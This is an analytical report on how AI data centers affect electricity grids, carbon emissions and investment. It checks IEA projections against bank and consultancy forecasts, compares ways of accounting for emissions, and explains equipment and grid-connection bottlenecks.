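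Long queues cause an immediate shortage of connections. British projects wait up to eight years, according to WiredGov's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* (2026), partly because equipment and new lines take years to arrive and partly because grid companies have to study and reserve capacity for projects that will never open. Grid companies also use the queue to decide what to build. Planning for every project in it may lead them to build lines that nobody needs and that other customers help pay for, while discounting it too heavily will leave no capacity for the next real project.

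## Fuels and carbon emissions

TRT Haber links the IEA's projected 70% rise in data center emissions by 2030 to the fossil fuels that the United States and China are using to power the growth of AI.

### The supply mix in three regions

According to Kitson, the November Outlook projects that in 2030 natural gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for data centers in the United States, coal will supply nearly half in China, and renewables will supply about 70% in the European Union.

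The European figure covers all data centers. The American one probably does too, since Common Dreams' *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers Set to* (2026) applies it to US data centers in general. Kitson applies the Chinese figure only to "AI data centres", but it may well cover all Chinese sites, because conventional and AI-focused data centers on the same grid get the same mix of power.

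Gas supplies about 40% of American electricity, and data centers there will depend on it much more than other customers do. Utilities want power stations they can turn on at any hour, and the IEA expects gas to provide much of this capacity in the United States and the Middle East. Coal supplies somewhat more than half of China's electricity today, and Chinese data centers will probably use about the same mix as other customers there. Renewables' share of the electricity for European data centers is well above their present share of all EU electricity, which is just under half. The difference may partly reflect operators' contracts with wind and solar farms.

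### The 70% rise in tonnes

In April the IEA projected that data center emissions would double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which implies about 175 million tonnes today. A 70% rise would bring that to about 300 million tonnes in 2030. The world's energy-related emissions are about 38 billion tonnes a year, according to Japan Beyond Coal's *Global Energy is Shifting*, a summary of the 2025 Outlook. If they stay at that level, data centers' share would rise from about 0.5% today to 0.8% in 2030.

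The increase of roughly 120 million tonnes is about 0.3% of world emissions. It could delay the possible 2025 peak only if all other emissions were almost flat.

A simple formula explains how emissions can rise 70% while electricity use doubles:

**emissions = electricity use × carbon intensity**

Data centers' carbon dioxide emissions would rise from 175 million tonnes today to 300 million tonnes in 2030, a factor of 1.7. Their electricity use would grow faster, from 485 TWh to 1,000 TWh, a factor of 2.06. Carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide released for each kilowatt-hour, would therefore fall by 17%, from about 360 grams to about 300 grams.

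Grids are becoming cleaner, which lowers the carbon intensity of electricity and the emissions of existing data centers even if their owners do nothing. The IEA expects renewables, gas and nuclear power together to meet all the growth in world electricity demand from 2026 to 2030, although coal remains the largest single source. Renewables and nuclear power will provide half of the world's electricity by 2030, and emissions from all power stations will stay roughly flat, according to REglobal's summary of *Electricity 2026*. Emissions from other uses of electricity must therefore fall slightly to offset the growth in emissions from data centers.

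The oil and gas crisis could slow this improvement. High gas prices have led power companies to burn more coal, and the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* forecasts a 1% rise in power sector emissions in 2026 before they level off in 2027.

The regional fuel shares allow a rough check of the 300 million tonnes. Gas plants release about 400 grams per kilowatt-hour and coal plants about 950. The table applies these rates to 2030 regional consumption, estimated from the IEA's April figures.

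| Region | Data center use, 2030 | Assumed supply | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 420 TWh | 60% gas, the rest free of emissions | 100 million tonnes |
| China | 280 TWh | 48% coal, the rest free of emissions | 130 million tonnes |
| Europe | 110 TWh | 70% renewables, the rest gas | 13 million tonnes |
| Rest of the world | 135 TWh | About today's world average, 450 grams per kilowatt-hour | 60 million tonnes |
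| Total | 945 TWh | | About 300 million tonnes |

The close match is partly luck. The American row leaves out coal, and if coal supplied 10% of that electricity, emissions would be 40 million tonnes higher. The European row is probably too high, because nuclear plants will supply some of the power that the table assigns to gas. Still, the check shows that the fuel shares and the 70% rise are consistent with each other.

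*US AI data centers could match Mexico's total CO2 output by 2030* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a much higher estimate. Mexico emits roughly 450 to 500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. To emit that much, American data centers would have to use more than 1,100 TWh of gas-fired electricity, more than the IEA projects all data centers worldwide will use from all sources. The estimate probably assumes that developers will build far more of their planned projects than the IEA expects.

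### Gas generators on site

Some developers plan to generate their own electricity, usually with gas turbines or engines next to the data center, mainly because grid connections take years. According to the IEA, an advanced AI data center costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including its computing equipment. If generators cost $2,000 per kilowatt, they would add less than a tenth to that, even with plenty of spare units. Many developers would pay this to open a year or two earlier.

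The IEA estimates that around 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation may power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. It tracked American projects by satellite and found that only about a fifth had started clearing land or building. Most data center developers still prefer a grid connection, and a turbine shortage may cancel out the time developers hope to save by generating power on site.

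A data center that relies on its own generators needs spare ones for breakdowns and maintenance, because it has no grid where other power stations take over when one fails. It also has to cope with sudden swings in the power use of AI chips. The IEA calculates that such a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, or 130 to 170 MW for a 100 MW data center. The agency expects data centers to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030.

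Because some of the units are spares, 15 to 27 GW of generators could serve only about 9 to 21 GW of data centers. At the average utilization of 48%, those data centers would use roughly 40 to 90 TWh a year, or 4% to 9% of the 1,000 TWh projected for 2030. In the table above, gas supplies about 250 TWh to American data centers, so most of that electricity must still come from the grid.

On-site power also tends to cost more than grid power. Suppose a 100 MW site draws 53 MW on average and has 150 MW of generators, which cost $300 million at $2,000 per kilowatt. If the owner needs to recover 10% of that each year, the equipment costs about $65 per megawatt-hour. Fuel adds about $34 if gas costs $4 per million British thermal units, which brings the total to nearly $100 before maintenance. American industrial customers typically pay around $85 per megawatt-hour for grid power.

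Emissions depend on how efficiently generators use their fuel. Burning gas releases about 200 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour of heat. A large combined-cycle power station, which uses its exhaust heat to drive a second turbine, turns about 55% of the heat into electricity and so releases about 360 grams per kilowatt-hour generated. Simpler turbines and engines that developers can install quickly convert about 40% and release 500 grams. That is about half as much as a coal plant releases, but about a third more than the American grid average of 369 grams reported in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026).

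### Three ways to assign emissions

A data center with its own generators is directly responsible for what they burn. For a site on a shared grid, analysts have to decide which emissions belong to it, and they use three methods:

- Average accounting applies the average carbon intensity of the local grid to all the electricity the site uses.
- Marginal accounting counts the emissions of the power stations that run because of the new demand.
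- Contract-based accounting counts the electricity that the operator has bought through contracts, even if other power stations supply the site at that moment.

The 100 MW site in the earlier example uses about 0.47 TWh a year. Suppose that its grid gets 50% of its electricity from nuclear power and renewables, 40% from gas and 10% from coal, and that the operator has a contract with a solar farm that produces 0.47 TWh a year.

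| Method | Carbon intensity | Yearly emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 255 grams per kilowatt-hour | 120,000 tonnes |
| Marginal, if a gas plant meets the new demand | 400 grams | 188,000 tonnes |
| Marginal, if a coal plant meets it | 950 grams | 447,000 tonnes |
| Contract-based | 0 grams | 0 tonnes |

A data center can be listed as emissions-free in its owner's annual report and as one of the region's larger polluters in a critic's analysis, even when both calculations are correct.

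Average accounting is best for adding up the emissions of a whole industry, because it assigns each tonne to exactly one customer. It is a poor guide to whether a new data center should go ahead, because a grid's nuclear plants and wind farms usually already produce as much as they can, so they can't supply the extra demand. Marginal accounting applies directly to that decision, but analysts have to model what would have happened without the data center. The result can also change over time, since a coal plant may meet the demand in the first year and a new wind farm may replace it later.

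American coal use rose by 10% in 2025, after years of decline, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). The IEA attributes the rise to strong growth in electricity demand and power companies switching from gas to coal. It also found that owners closed coal plants more slowly. Data centers accounted for about half of the growth in American electricity demand that year, so their marginal emissions were probably well above the grid average in places with spare coal capacity.

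Contract-based accounting credits companies for the clean power they buy, but it usually compares totals for a whole year. The solar farm in the example produces nothing at night, when the data center still runs. If 35% of the site's consumption coincides with the farm's output, the other 65% comes from the grid and causes about 78,000 tonnes of emissions at the average carbon intensity. The contract may also have very little effect on emissions if the solar farm would have opened anyway and sold its power to someone else.

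Carbon intensity can be hard to estimate even with detailed data on individual sites. A Harvard University study found that 403 large American data centers used 82 TWh between May 2024 and April 2025 and caused 25.7 million tonnes of emissions, more than Denmark's (reported in Borenstein and McDermott, 2026, *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution*). Those numbers imply a carbon intensity of about 313 grams per kilowatt-hour, 15% below the national average of 369.

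An earlier version of the study, by Guidi and colleagues, estimated that the same number of sites emitted more than 52 million tonnes, with a carbon intensity 52% above the national average. Its estimate of electricity use, 2.1% of the American total, was only slightly higher than the published one. The published emissions estimate is therefore lower almost entirely because of a lower carbon intensity, which also reversed the earlier conclusion that large data centers use dirtier power than other customers. Several outside experts told the Associated Press that the published results were realistic and that modeling was reasonable because companies disclose so little.

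### Clean power and nuclear contracts

Technology companies are the largest corporate buyers of clean power. They mostly use power purchase agreements, long-term contracts to buy a plant's output at an agreed price. The promised income can help developers borrow the money to build new wind and solar farms. The technology sector accounted for around 40% of corporate renewables agreements signed in 2025, according to the IEA.

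Data center companies have renewables agreements for nearly 240 TWh a year, equivalent to almost half of the sector's current consumption. To maintain that share in 2030, they would need contracts for about 500 TWh a year, so they would have to sign more in five years than they have in total so far.

The biggest technology companies are failing to meet their own climate targets, and their electricity use rose 240% between 2022 and 2025, according to a report by the advocacy group Climate Action Against Disinformation that Borenstein and McDermott cite. The 240% figure is hard to believe, because the IEA found that the combined use of Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta grew by 20% in 2024. To reach 240%, their use would have had to grow by about 68% a year in the other two years.

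At the UN climate talks in November, Turkey and the International Telecommunication Union launched a pledge to run data centers on clean power and publish more about their environmental effects. The pledge is voluntary, so its main value may be better data on those effects if large operators sign.

Nuclear power suits data centers because reactors run day and night and release no carbon dioxide while operating. Data center companies had agreements linked to about 45 GW of small modular reactors by the end of 2025, up from 25 GW a year earlier, according to the IEA. The reactors' makers hope to build most of the parts in factories. If companies built all 45 GW and ran the reactors 90% of the time, they would produce about 355 TWh a year, nearly three quarters of what data centers used in 2025.

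The IEA expects the first of these nuclear projects only around 2030, so they will hardly affect emissions before then. It forecasts that nuclear output will stay roughly stable in the United States and the European Union through 2030, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Most of the agreements are for designs that no one has built commercially, and many of the projects will probably fail or finish late.

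Technology companies also sign contracts with conventional nuclear plants. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had closed in 2019 and which its owner committed to restarting. Restarting a reactor adds clean electricity to the grid. A contract with a reactor that is already running lowers the buyer's contract-based emissions but adds no electricity, unless the reactor would otherwise have closed.

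### Savings from AI elsewhere

AI can also reduce emissions outside data centers by helping factories, power grids and buildings waste less energy. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That is about 3,600 TWh, three times what the IEA projects data centers will use that year. If the saved energy had the average carbon content of world energy, emissions would fall by around 1.1 billion tonnes, about three times the 350 million tonnes projected for data centers.

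The IEA describes this as a potential that depends on companies and governments removing barriers to AI. In its survey of energy companies, a lack of digital skills was the largest barrier. Energy data is often fragmented or private, and open data policies cover only 10% of world electricity consumption. Much equipment also lacks the sensors and controls that AI would need.

Al Gore, the former US vice president, is more optimistic. He told the Associated Press that a study by the economist Nicholas Stern predicts a 6% to 9% cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2030. That cut would be at least twice the IEA's percentage and come five years sooner, and the barriers the agency describes make it look unlikely.

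Simon Stiell, the UN climate chief, argued at the launch of the Antalya pledge that such savings "cannot excuse rising pollution now". Timing supports his argument, because data centers emit carbon dioxide as soon as they open, while the savings depend on many other organizations first changing how they work.

Economic growth could also cancel out the savings. The IEA estimates that growth driven by AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, compared with a potential saving of about 3%, so the net effect could be a small decrease or a small increase. The agency thinks energy policies and technologies will matter much more than either effect.

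Another problem is that the savings and the emissions come largely from different kinds of AI. A program that adjusts a cement kiln or predicts a transformer failure may need very little computing, whereas chatbots, video generators and agents drive much of the demand for new data centers. So most of the industrial savings might be possible with far fewer data centers than the IEA projects. More powerful general models could weaken this objection if they discover better materials or make efficiency software much cheaper to write, but the IEA's 13 exajoules of savings come from uses that already exist.

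Waste heat from data centers can also save heating fuel. Borenstein and McDermott report an IEA estimate that it could heat around 10% of European homes by 2030 if district heating systems used all of it. About 110 TWh of electricity would provide 5.5 MWh of heat for each of roughly 20 million homes, enough for a small, well-insulated apartment. The practical total will be much lower because data centers produce heat all summer and many are too far from homes to supply them.

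## The $4 trillion of investment

Investors put $565 billion into data centers in 2025 and will spend about $4 trillion more by 2030, according to Eastmoney's report on the November Outlook. About $3 trillion of the new money will go to AI-focused sites and the rest to conventional ones.

### What the money buys

Press reports on the Outlook do not list what the $4 trillion covers, but construction costs show that it must include chips and servers. Bank of America estimated in October 2026 that a new data center costs $49 million per megawatt, 78% of it for computing equipment, according to EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026), which relies on a Reuters report. At that rate, a 100 MW site would cost $4.9 billion.

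| Part of a 100 MW data center | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $3.14 billion | 64% |
| Other computing equipment, such as storage and networks | $0.68 billion | 14% |
| Everything else, mainly the building, cooling and power supply | $1.08 billion | 22% |

Other estimates are close to this. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives roughly $50 billion per gigawatt, and the IEA's range for an advanced AI data center works out to $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt.

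In the IEA's April projection, the world adds 112 GW of installed capacity between 2025 and 2030. At Bank of America's prices, that capacity would cost about $1.2 trillion excluding computing equipment, less than a third of the IEA's total.

The $3 trillion for AI also passes a rough check. AI-focused sites are projected to use at least 310 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025, which would take about 74 GW of extra capacity at 48% utilization. That capacity would cost between $3 trillion and $3.7 trillion by the IEA's cost figures.

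The total probably leaves out the power stations and grid lines that supply the sites. The IEA tracks those separately and expects the world to invest $1.6 trillion in electricity supply and infrastructure in 2026, according to the slides for its *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026). Including new power stations would change the $4 trillion very little, since even 100 GW of them would cost $200 billion at $2,000 per kilowatt, or 5% of the total. Gas generators on data center sites are harder to classify, but the 15 to 27 GW that the IEA thinks possible by 2030 would cost at most $54 billion at the same price.

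### How 2025 compares

In a November 2025 statement quoted by Energymagz, IEA director Fatih Birol said he expected data center investment to reach $580 billion that year. The agency later put the figure at $565 billion, only 3% lower, though most of the year had passed when Birol spoke. Investment still grew by about 13% from the half a trillion dollars the IEA reported for 2024.

Birol compared the $580 billion with the $540 billion that the world was spending on oil supply. The revised figure is still above $540 billion. In April 2026 the IEA went further and said that five technology companies' capital expenditure had overtaken global investment in oil and gas production. Those companies spent a little over $400 billion in 2025, which is less than oil supply alone received, so the IEA was probably using their planned spending for 2026.

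Data centers also received about 40% more investment in 2025 than the world's electricity grids, which get roughly $400 billion a year according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report*. Total energy investment is much larger, at $3.4 trillion in 2026 according to the IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026*.

These comparisons make data centers look more like permanent infrastructure than they are. If computing equipment accounted for 78% of the $565 billion, about $440 billion went to machines that will need replacing in around five years, and about $125 billion to things that last longer. A transmission line can stay in service for 40 years or more. A grid company that stopped investing would still have most of its network a decade later, but if a data center owner stopped buying servers, the existing ones would soon be obsolete.

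### What $800 billion a year implies

Investment of $4 trillion from 2026 to 2030 would average $800 billion a year. To reach that total, annual investment would have to grow by about 12% a year from $565 billion in 2025, to just under $1 trillion in 2030.

Spending in 2026 is growing much faster than that. The IEA expected the five technology companies to increase their capital expenditure by 75%, from over $400 billion to over $700 billion. Higher spending by investors in 2026 leaves less of the $4 trillion for the following four years.

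| Assumption about 2026 | Data center investment in 2026 | Average left for each year from 2027 to 2030 | What happens after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth of 12% | $630 billion | $840 billion | Growth continues at 12% |
| Two thirds of the companies' extra $300 billion goes to data centers | $765 billion | $810 billion | Growth slows to about 2% a year |
| All of the extra $300 billion goes to data centers | $865 billion | $785 billion | The average is 9% below 2026 |
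| All data center investment grows by 75% | $990 billion | $755 billion | The average is 24% below 2026 |

The $4 trillion therefore fits spending that levels off after 2026 better than spending that keeps growing. The IEA knew about the companies' plans when it published its similar April figure of $3.9 trillion, so it presumably expected spending to level off. Spending could level off without a fall in construction if equipment became cheaper. For example, if memory prices fell back toward normal after their tenfold rise, companies could buy the same number of servers for less.

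The table allows only a rough comparison, because company capital spending and data center investment are different measures. The IEA describes the five companies' spending as "largely on data centres", but Amazon's also covers warehouses and delivery equipment. Data center investment includes spending by other companies, such as Chinese cloud companies, developers that rent out space, and banks that run their own server rooms.

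It is also unclear which five companies the IEA counted. Enlit lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Equinix. Equinix is a colocation company whose capital spending is tiny compared with the other four's, so the total would hardly change if the IEA had counted a different fifth company.

### Bank of America and other estimates

Bank of America expects much more spending than the IEA does. In an October note, the bank put data center spending at $1 trillion in 2026 and $2.1 trillion "by 2028", according to EconoTimes. The second number must be for 2028 alone, because a total of $2.1 trillion for 2026 to 2028 would mean that spending falls by almost half after 2026, and the bank expects rapid growth.

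Different definitions seem to explain little of the gap, because the two estimates are close for past years and so probably count similar things. The bank valued the market at $275 billion in 2022. The IEA said investment nearly doubled between 2022 and 2024, which implies a little over $250 billion in 2022. The bank also projected $2.93 trillion in 2030, with average growth of 37% a year from 2025. That implies about $607 billion in 2025, only 7% above the IEA's figure.

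Inflation explains a small part of the difference. The IEA often gives investment in the prices of a fixed year, while banks usually forecast the dollars companies will actually pay. If prices rose by 3% a year, $1 trillion at 2025 prices would become $1.16 trillion in 2030. But Bank of America's figure for 2030 is nearly three times what investment would be that year if it grew steadily toward the IEA's total.

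Most of the gap must therefore come from different expectations about growth. At $49 million per megawatt, $1 trillion would buy about 20 GW of data centers in 2026, which is within the 25 GW of AI servers a year that memory makers can supply. In 2028, $2.1 trillion would buy 43 GW at the same price. The IEA expects shipments of only about 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030, so the bank's forecast requires much more chip and memory production, much higher prices, or both. If production stayed at 25 GW a year, spending $2.1 trillion would mean paying about $84 million per megawatt. Some of the money would also replace old servers in existing buildings, adding little capacity.

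Some forecasts are higher than the IEA's and others are lower. The property company JLL expects up to $3 trillion over five years, according to DCNN's *Global data centre build-out projected to require $3tn*. PwC's *data centre outlook*, which the accounting and consulting firm commissioned from Oxford Economics, projects that spending will rise from roughly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2030. The consultancy McKinsey projected that computing power for AI alone could cost $5.2 trillion by 2030.

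| Forecaster | Period | Total | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| JLL, in DCNN | Five years | Up to $3 trillion | Includes $1.2 trillion of real estate value |
| IEA | 2026 to 2030 | About $4 trillion | Three quarters for AI-focused sites |
| PwC | 2026 to 2030 | About $4.75 trillion | Assumes an even rise between the two years it gives |
| McKinsey, in *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big* | To 2030 | $5.2 trillion | AI only |
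| Bank of America, in EconoTimes | 2026 to 2030 | About $10 trillion | Assumes steady growth between the years it gives |

Definitions matter far more when a forecast leaves out computing equipment. PwC's *Global infrastructure spending to top $150 trillion through 2050* (2026) puts annual investment in data center buildings at $252 billion in 2027, less than a third of what PwC projects for buildings and equipment together. Comparing the buildings-only figure with the IEA's $800 billion a year would wrongly suggest that PwC expects a much smaller boom.

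### The "$32 trillion" headline

One headline on Udinmwen's TechRadar article about the Outlook refers to "AI's $32 trillion data center boom" and attributes the warning to the IEA. Another gives the extra spending as $4 trillion, which is the IEA's figure.

The larger number almost certainly comes from PwC's *Global investment in AI infrastructure to hit US$31.6 trillion through 2050* (September 2026). That figure is for data center spending, but it covers 25 years, and the IEA did not produce it. Spending $32 trillion by 2030 would require more than $6 trillion a year, nearly twice what the world invests in all forms of energy.

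PwC's total is so large mainly because companies keep buying replacement chips. Computing equipment makes up 70% of spending in 2026 and 93% in 2050, when annual spending reaches $1.8 trillion. Only about 15% of PwC's central figure falls in the years up to 2030. The total is very uncertain, ranging from about $22 trillion to $50 trillion depending mostly on how quickly people adopt AI.

### How companies pay for it

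A technology company that pays for a data center from its other profits doesn't need a lender's approval and can keep building as long as its managers and shareholders agree. But the IEA thinks data center investment has become too large for company balance sheets alone, and that capital markets will have to provide much of the money.

A company can borrow by issuing bonds, which it repays from its general income, so lenders to a company like Microsoft take little risk on any single data center. JLL expects about $870 billion of new debt over five years, or 29% of the total investment it forecasts. The same share of the IEA's $4 trillion would be almost $1.2 trillion, an average of more than $230 billion a year.

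Leases let technology companies use a data center without paying for the building upfront. A developer borrows money to build it, and a technology company agrees to rent it for perhaps 15 years. The lender mainly cares whether the tenant will pay the rent. In the 100 MW example, the developer would finance about $1.1 billion, while the tenant would still need $3.8 billion for computing equipment. The tenant could buy the equipment or rent computing power from a newer cloud company, which may have borrowed against its own chips and customer contracts.

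Leasing also makes technology companies' accounts a less reliable guide to construction. A leased building's cost usually appears in the developer's capital spending, while the technology company reports rent over many years. If technology companies moved from owning to leasing, their reported capital spending could level off while construction continued to grow.

Chips are harder to finance than buildings because they lose value quickly. The owner of an empty building in a good location can find another tenant, but a five-year-old chip may be worth very little. PwC expects servers and AI chips to need replacing every four to six years, and estimates that each dollar of construction commits the market to roughly $12 of later equipment spending. In the 100 MW example, that is about $13 billion, enough for between three and four complete sets of equipment at today's prices. PwC thinks investors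 often underestimate this risk.

### What would make investors stop

Investors need data centers to earn back the cost of their chips before the chips become obsolete. The computing equipment in the 100 MW example costs about $760 million a year if it lasts five years. The building adds $54 million a year over 20 years, and electricity about $40 million at typical American industrial prices. The site would need revenue of more than $850 million a year to cover these three costs, before staff, interest or any profit.

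Electricity is only about 5% of that, so higher power prices alone are unlikely to stop investors. How long the chips stay useful matters much more. The equipment would cost about $640 million a year if spread over six years, and about $955 million a year over four. If a new generation of chips made older ones uncompetitive two years early, a profitable site could start losing money.

If 78% of the $3 trillion for AI-focused sites is spent on equipment that lasts five years, owners will need to recover about $470 billion a year by 2030 on that equipment alone. Some of this can come from advertising rather than AI services, because companies such as Google and Meta also use AI to sell more ads. AI model providers' revenue rose fivefold in a year, which helps explain why investors are willing to pay. But growth at that rate cannot last long, and competition may force providers to pass savings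 from falling costs on to customers instead of keeping them as profit.

PwC warns that the later years of the boom will become harder to fund if adoption stalls or prices weaken. In its slower-adoption scenario, spending through 2050 is about $10 trillion lower and many data centers are half empty. In another scenario, a trade war restricts the supply of advanced chips, and annual investment is roughly $550 billion by 2030, about half of PwC's central projection and close to what investors spent in 2025.

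Forecasters disagree about how likely a sudden stop in investment is. JLL, which earns fees from data center deals, says that property metrics "do not point to a bubble". PwC expects enough capital to be available and sees electricity supply as the tighter limit. The IEA puts more weight on market sentiment and expects the pace of construction to depend on interest rates, the wider economy and what investors think AI will earn. The IEA's view seems better supported. Low vacancy and signed leases show that technology companies want the space, but are weak evidence that those companies will earn enough from AI to keep paying for it.

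A few customers account for a large part of the planned spending, which adds to the risk. OpenAI has announced plans for 20 GW of data centers worldwide. At $50 billion per gigawatt, they would cost $1 trillion, a quarter of the IEA's total. That is twice the $500 billion announced for Stargate, OpenAI's project with Oracle, SoftBank and the Emirati investment firm MGX. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he hopes to eventually add a gigawatt every week. That would cost about $2.6 trillion a year, more than Bank of America expects the world to spend in 2028.

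If investors became more cautious, developers without a tenant would probably lose funding first, followed by newer cloud companies that rely on debt. The largest technology companies could keep building for longer, since they have profits from other businesses and might welcome cheaper chips and less competition for grid connections. They could also cut spending quickly, because most of a data center's cost is equipment, which they order in stages.

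## Equipment shortages, grid delays and local opposition

A data center developer with plenty of money may still have to wait years for a grid connection, a transformer or chips. In April 2026 the IEA found that these bottlenecks had tightened over the previous year, and it cites them to explain why record spending has not raised its 2030 projection by much. The main bottlenecks are grid connections, transformers and other electrical equipment, gas turbines, chip packaging and high-end memory. Local opposition has also stopped or delayed some projects.

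The table shows when each item would arrive if a developer ordered it in late 2026. The wait time for memory is from *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's findings, and the others are from the IEA.

| Item | Wait | Arrival if ordered in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Up to 5 to 10 years in many places | As late as 2031 to 2036 |
| Gas turbine | About 5 years | 2031 |
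| Transformer | 2 to 3 years | 2028 to 2029 |
| High-end memory | 1 to 2 years | 2027 to 2028 |

The longest waits for turbines and grid connections already extend past 2030, so many of those that will serve data centers that year must be on order now.

These waits mostly overlap. A site that needs five years for its grid connection, three for its transformers and two and a half for construction can open after about five years if the developer starts everything early enough. Cutting the transformer wait to one year would not help that site, but it could help one where the grid has spare capacity.

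### Grid connections

A grid company's engineers study each connection request, and the studies depend on one another. If a 500 MW project drops out, the company may have to redo its calculations for the projects behind it in the queue. The same engineers study new power stations and batteries. In Texas, requests from large users grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026, much faster than a grid company can train engineers.

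If the study shows that the network is full, the company has to build a substation or a new line. A line may cross the land of hundreds of owners and need permits from several local governments, and any of them can object.

Regulators also want to clear weak projects out of the queue and serve the most advanced ones first. Some grid companies offer "non-firm" connections, which let them cut a customer's supply when the grid is short of capacity. Suppose a substation has room for another 100 MW except during the 90 busiest hours of the year, about 1% of the time. A data center that needs full grid supply all year must wait for an upgrade, but one that can use batteries or generators during those hours could connect much sooner.

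Grid companies could also carry more power on existing lines. They often set a line's limit for hot, still weather, because a line sags toward the ground as it heats up. Sensors can detect when wind and cold air allow it to carry more. The IEA estimates that such technologies, together with more flexible rules, could connect up to 1,600 GW of the more than 2,500 GW of projects stalled in queues worldwide. Those totals include wind and solar farms and batteries, so data centers would get only part of the benefit.

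### Transformers and gas turbines

A large data center needs big transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, where it connects to the high-voltage grid, and smaller ones near its server halls. O'Sullivan (2026) writes in *Data centers and AI* that large transformers used to take 6 to 12 months to arrive and now take 24 to 48, with waits of up to five years for the highest voltages. O'Sullivan cites no source for these times, but they are roughly consistent with the IEA's average of two to three years.

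Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and GE Vernova are among the main makers of large transformers, which they build to order. Workers wind much of the copper by hand, a skill that takes years to learn. The cores need a special electrical steel that few mills produce, and the United States has only one producer. Hitachi Energy is building a $457 million transformer factory in Virginia but doesn't expect to open it until 2028.

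Data centers also need switchgear, which controls the current and cuts it off when something fails. *Global Power Equipment Boom 2026* (Fazal, 2026) lists two big switchgear suppliers, Eaton and Schneider, among the companies gaining from AI construction. Newer designs with higher voltages will need more power electronics. Some of these depend on materials from a few producers, mainly in China, and governments have already restricted trade in some of those materials.

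The shortage of gas turbines affects data centers mainly through the power stations that supply them, although some developers also want turbines for their own sites. Gas turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most large turbines. The blades have to survive gas hotter than the melting point of their metal, and the few foundries that can cast them also supply jet engine makers.

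The manufacturers are wary of building more factories because a boom in American gas plants collapsed in the early 2000s and left them with too much capacity. *The IEA Weighs in* expects them to expand existing factories modestly and build few new ones. GE Vernova, for example, plans to increase production from about 20 GW of turbines a year in mid-2026 to 24 GW by 2028. Mitsubishi, however, said in 2025 that it would try to double its output within two years.

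A turbine shortage does not limit data centers everywhere. A region with spare power stations may not need new ones for several years, and solar farms with batteries can supply some of the growth in demand without turbines.

### Chip packaging and memory

Packaging, the last stage of chip production, encloses the silicon and connects it to power and cooling. For AI chips, it also joins the processor to several stacks of memory through thousands of tiny connections. One bad connection can ruin a package full of expensive parts, so a new production line takes time to become reliable. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, does much of this packaging.

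Packaging was one of the main limits on AI chip production in 2025, when TSMC set out to double its packaging capacity. The American company Amkor is building a packaging plant in Arizona and expects to start production there in 2028.

Memory became a tighter limit in late 2025. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, the fast, stacked type that AI chips need. The leading AI chip systems had less than 150 gigabytes of this memory in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027, according to the IEA.

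Each gigabyte also takes up three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so a system with 1,000 gigabytes displaces about 3,000 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for nearly 190 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. Makers can supply more memory for AI by producing less for laptops and phones, which helps explain why memory prices rose so sharply.

Micron expects the first output from a new factory in Idaho in mid-2027, and Samsung plans to start a new production line in Pyeongtaek in 2028. Those dates fit the IEA's view that the shortage will last until at least late 2027.

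The war in the Middle East has created another risk for chip supply. Chip factories use helium to cool equipment and keep it free of contamination, and the most advanced processes have no substitute for it. Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium before the war, and strikes damaged its plants. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea had bought more than half of their helium from the Gulf. In April 2026 the IEA reported that chipmakers were using stocks and other suppliers to maintain production. A long shortage could reduce server shipments and slow the growth of electricity use, even if every data center had a grid connection.

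### Finished buildings without power

A data center takes two or three years to build, according to O'Sullivan, while a high-voltage line or substation takes about twice as long and a full plan for expanding a grid can take 10 to 15 years. The IEA's April 2025 study gave four to eight years for a new transmission line in advanced economies. A large nuclear plant often takes a decade or more.

The difference comes mainly from approvals rather than from how hard the buildings are to construct. A developer can build a data center on one plot of land with one set of permits, but a power line needs agreement along its whole route. Grid companies also have to persuade a regulator that the investment is necessary, which is hard to do before customers commit to using the line.

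Two data centers in Santa Clara, California, were built before the grid could fully power them. Digital Realty, a large data center owner, applied to build one of them in 2019. In November 2025, Bloomberg reported that the building was still an empty shell without full power, and that a nearby 48 MW data center built by Stack Infrastructure was also vacant. The city's utility was spending $450 million on upgrades that it expected to finish in 2028.

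Waiting for power costs a data center's owner much more if the computing equipment is already installed. At Bank of America's average costs, a 48 MW site needs about $520 million for its building, cooling and power supply, and $1.8 billion for computing equipment. If the owner needs a 10% return, each year of delay with an empty building costs about $52 million. Computing equipment with a five-year life would lose about another $370 million of its value each year. Owners therefore have a strong reason not to install it until they know when the power will arrive.

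### Power or chips?

Morales's article on the November Outlook includes the line "The real bottleneck isn't AI chips, but power grids." Some technology executives agree. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that his problem was a lack of buildings with power, and that he might have chips in stock that he could not plug in. A few months earlier, Andy Jassy of Amazon had called power the single biggest constraint.

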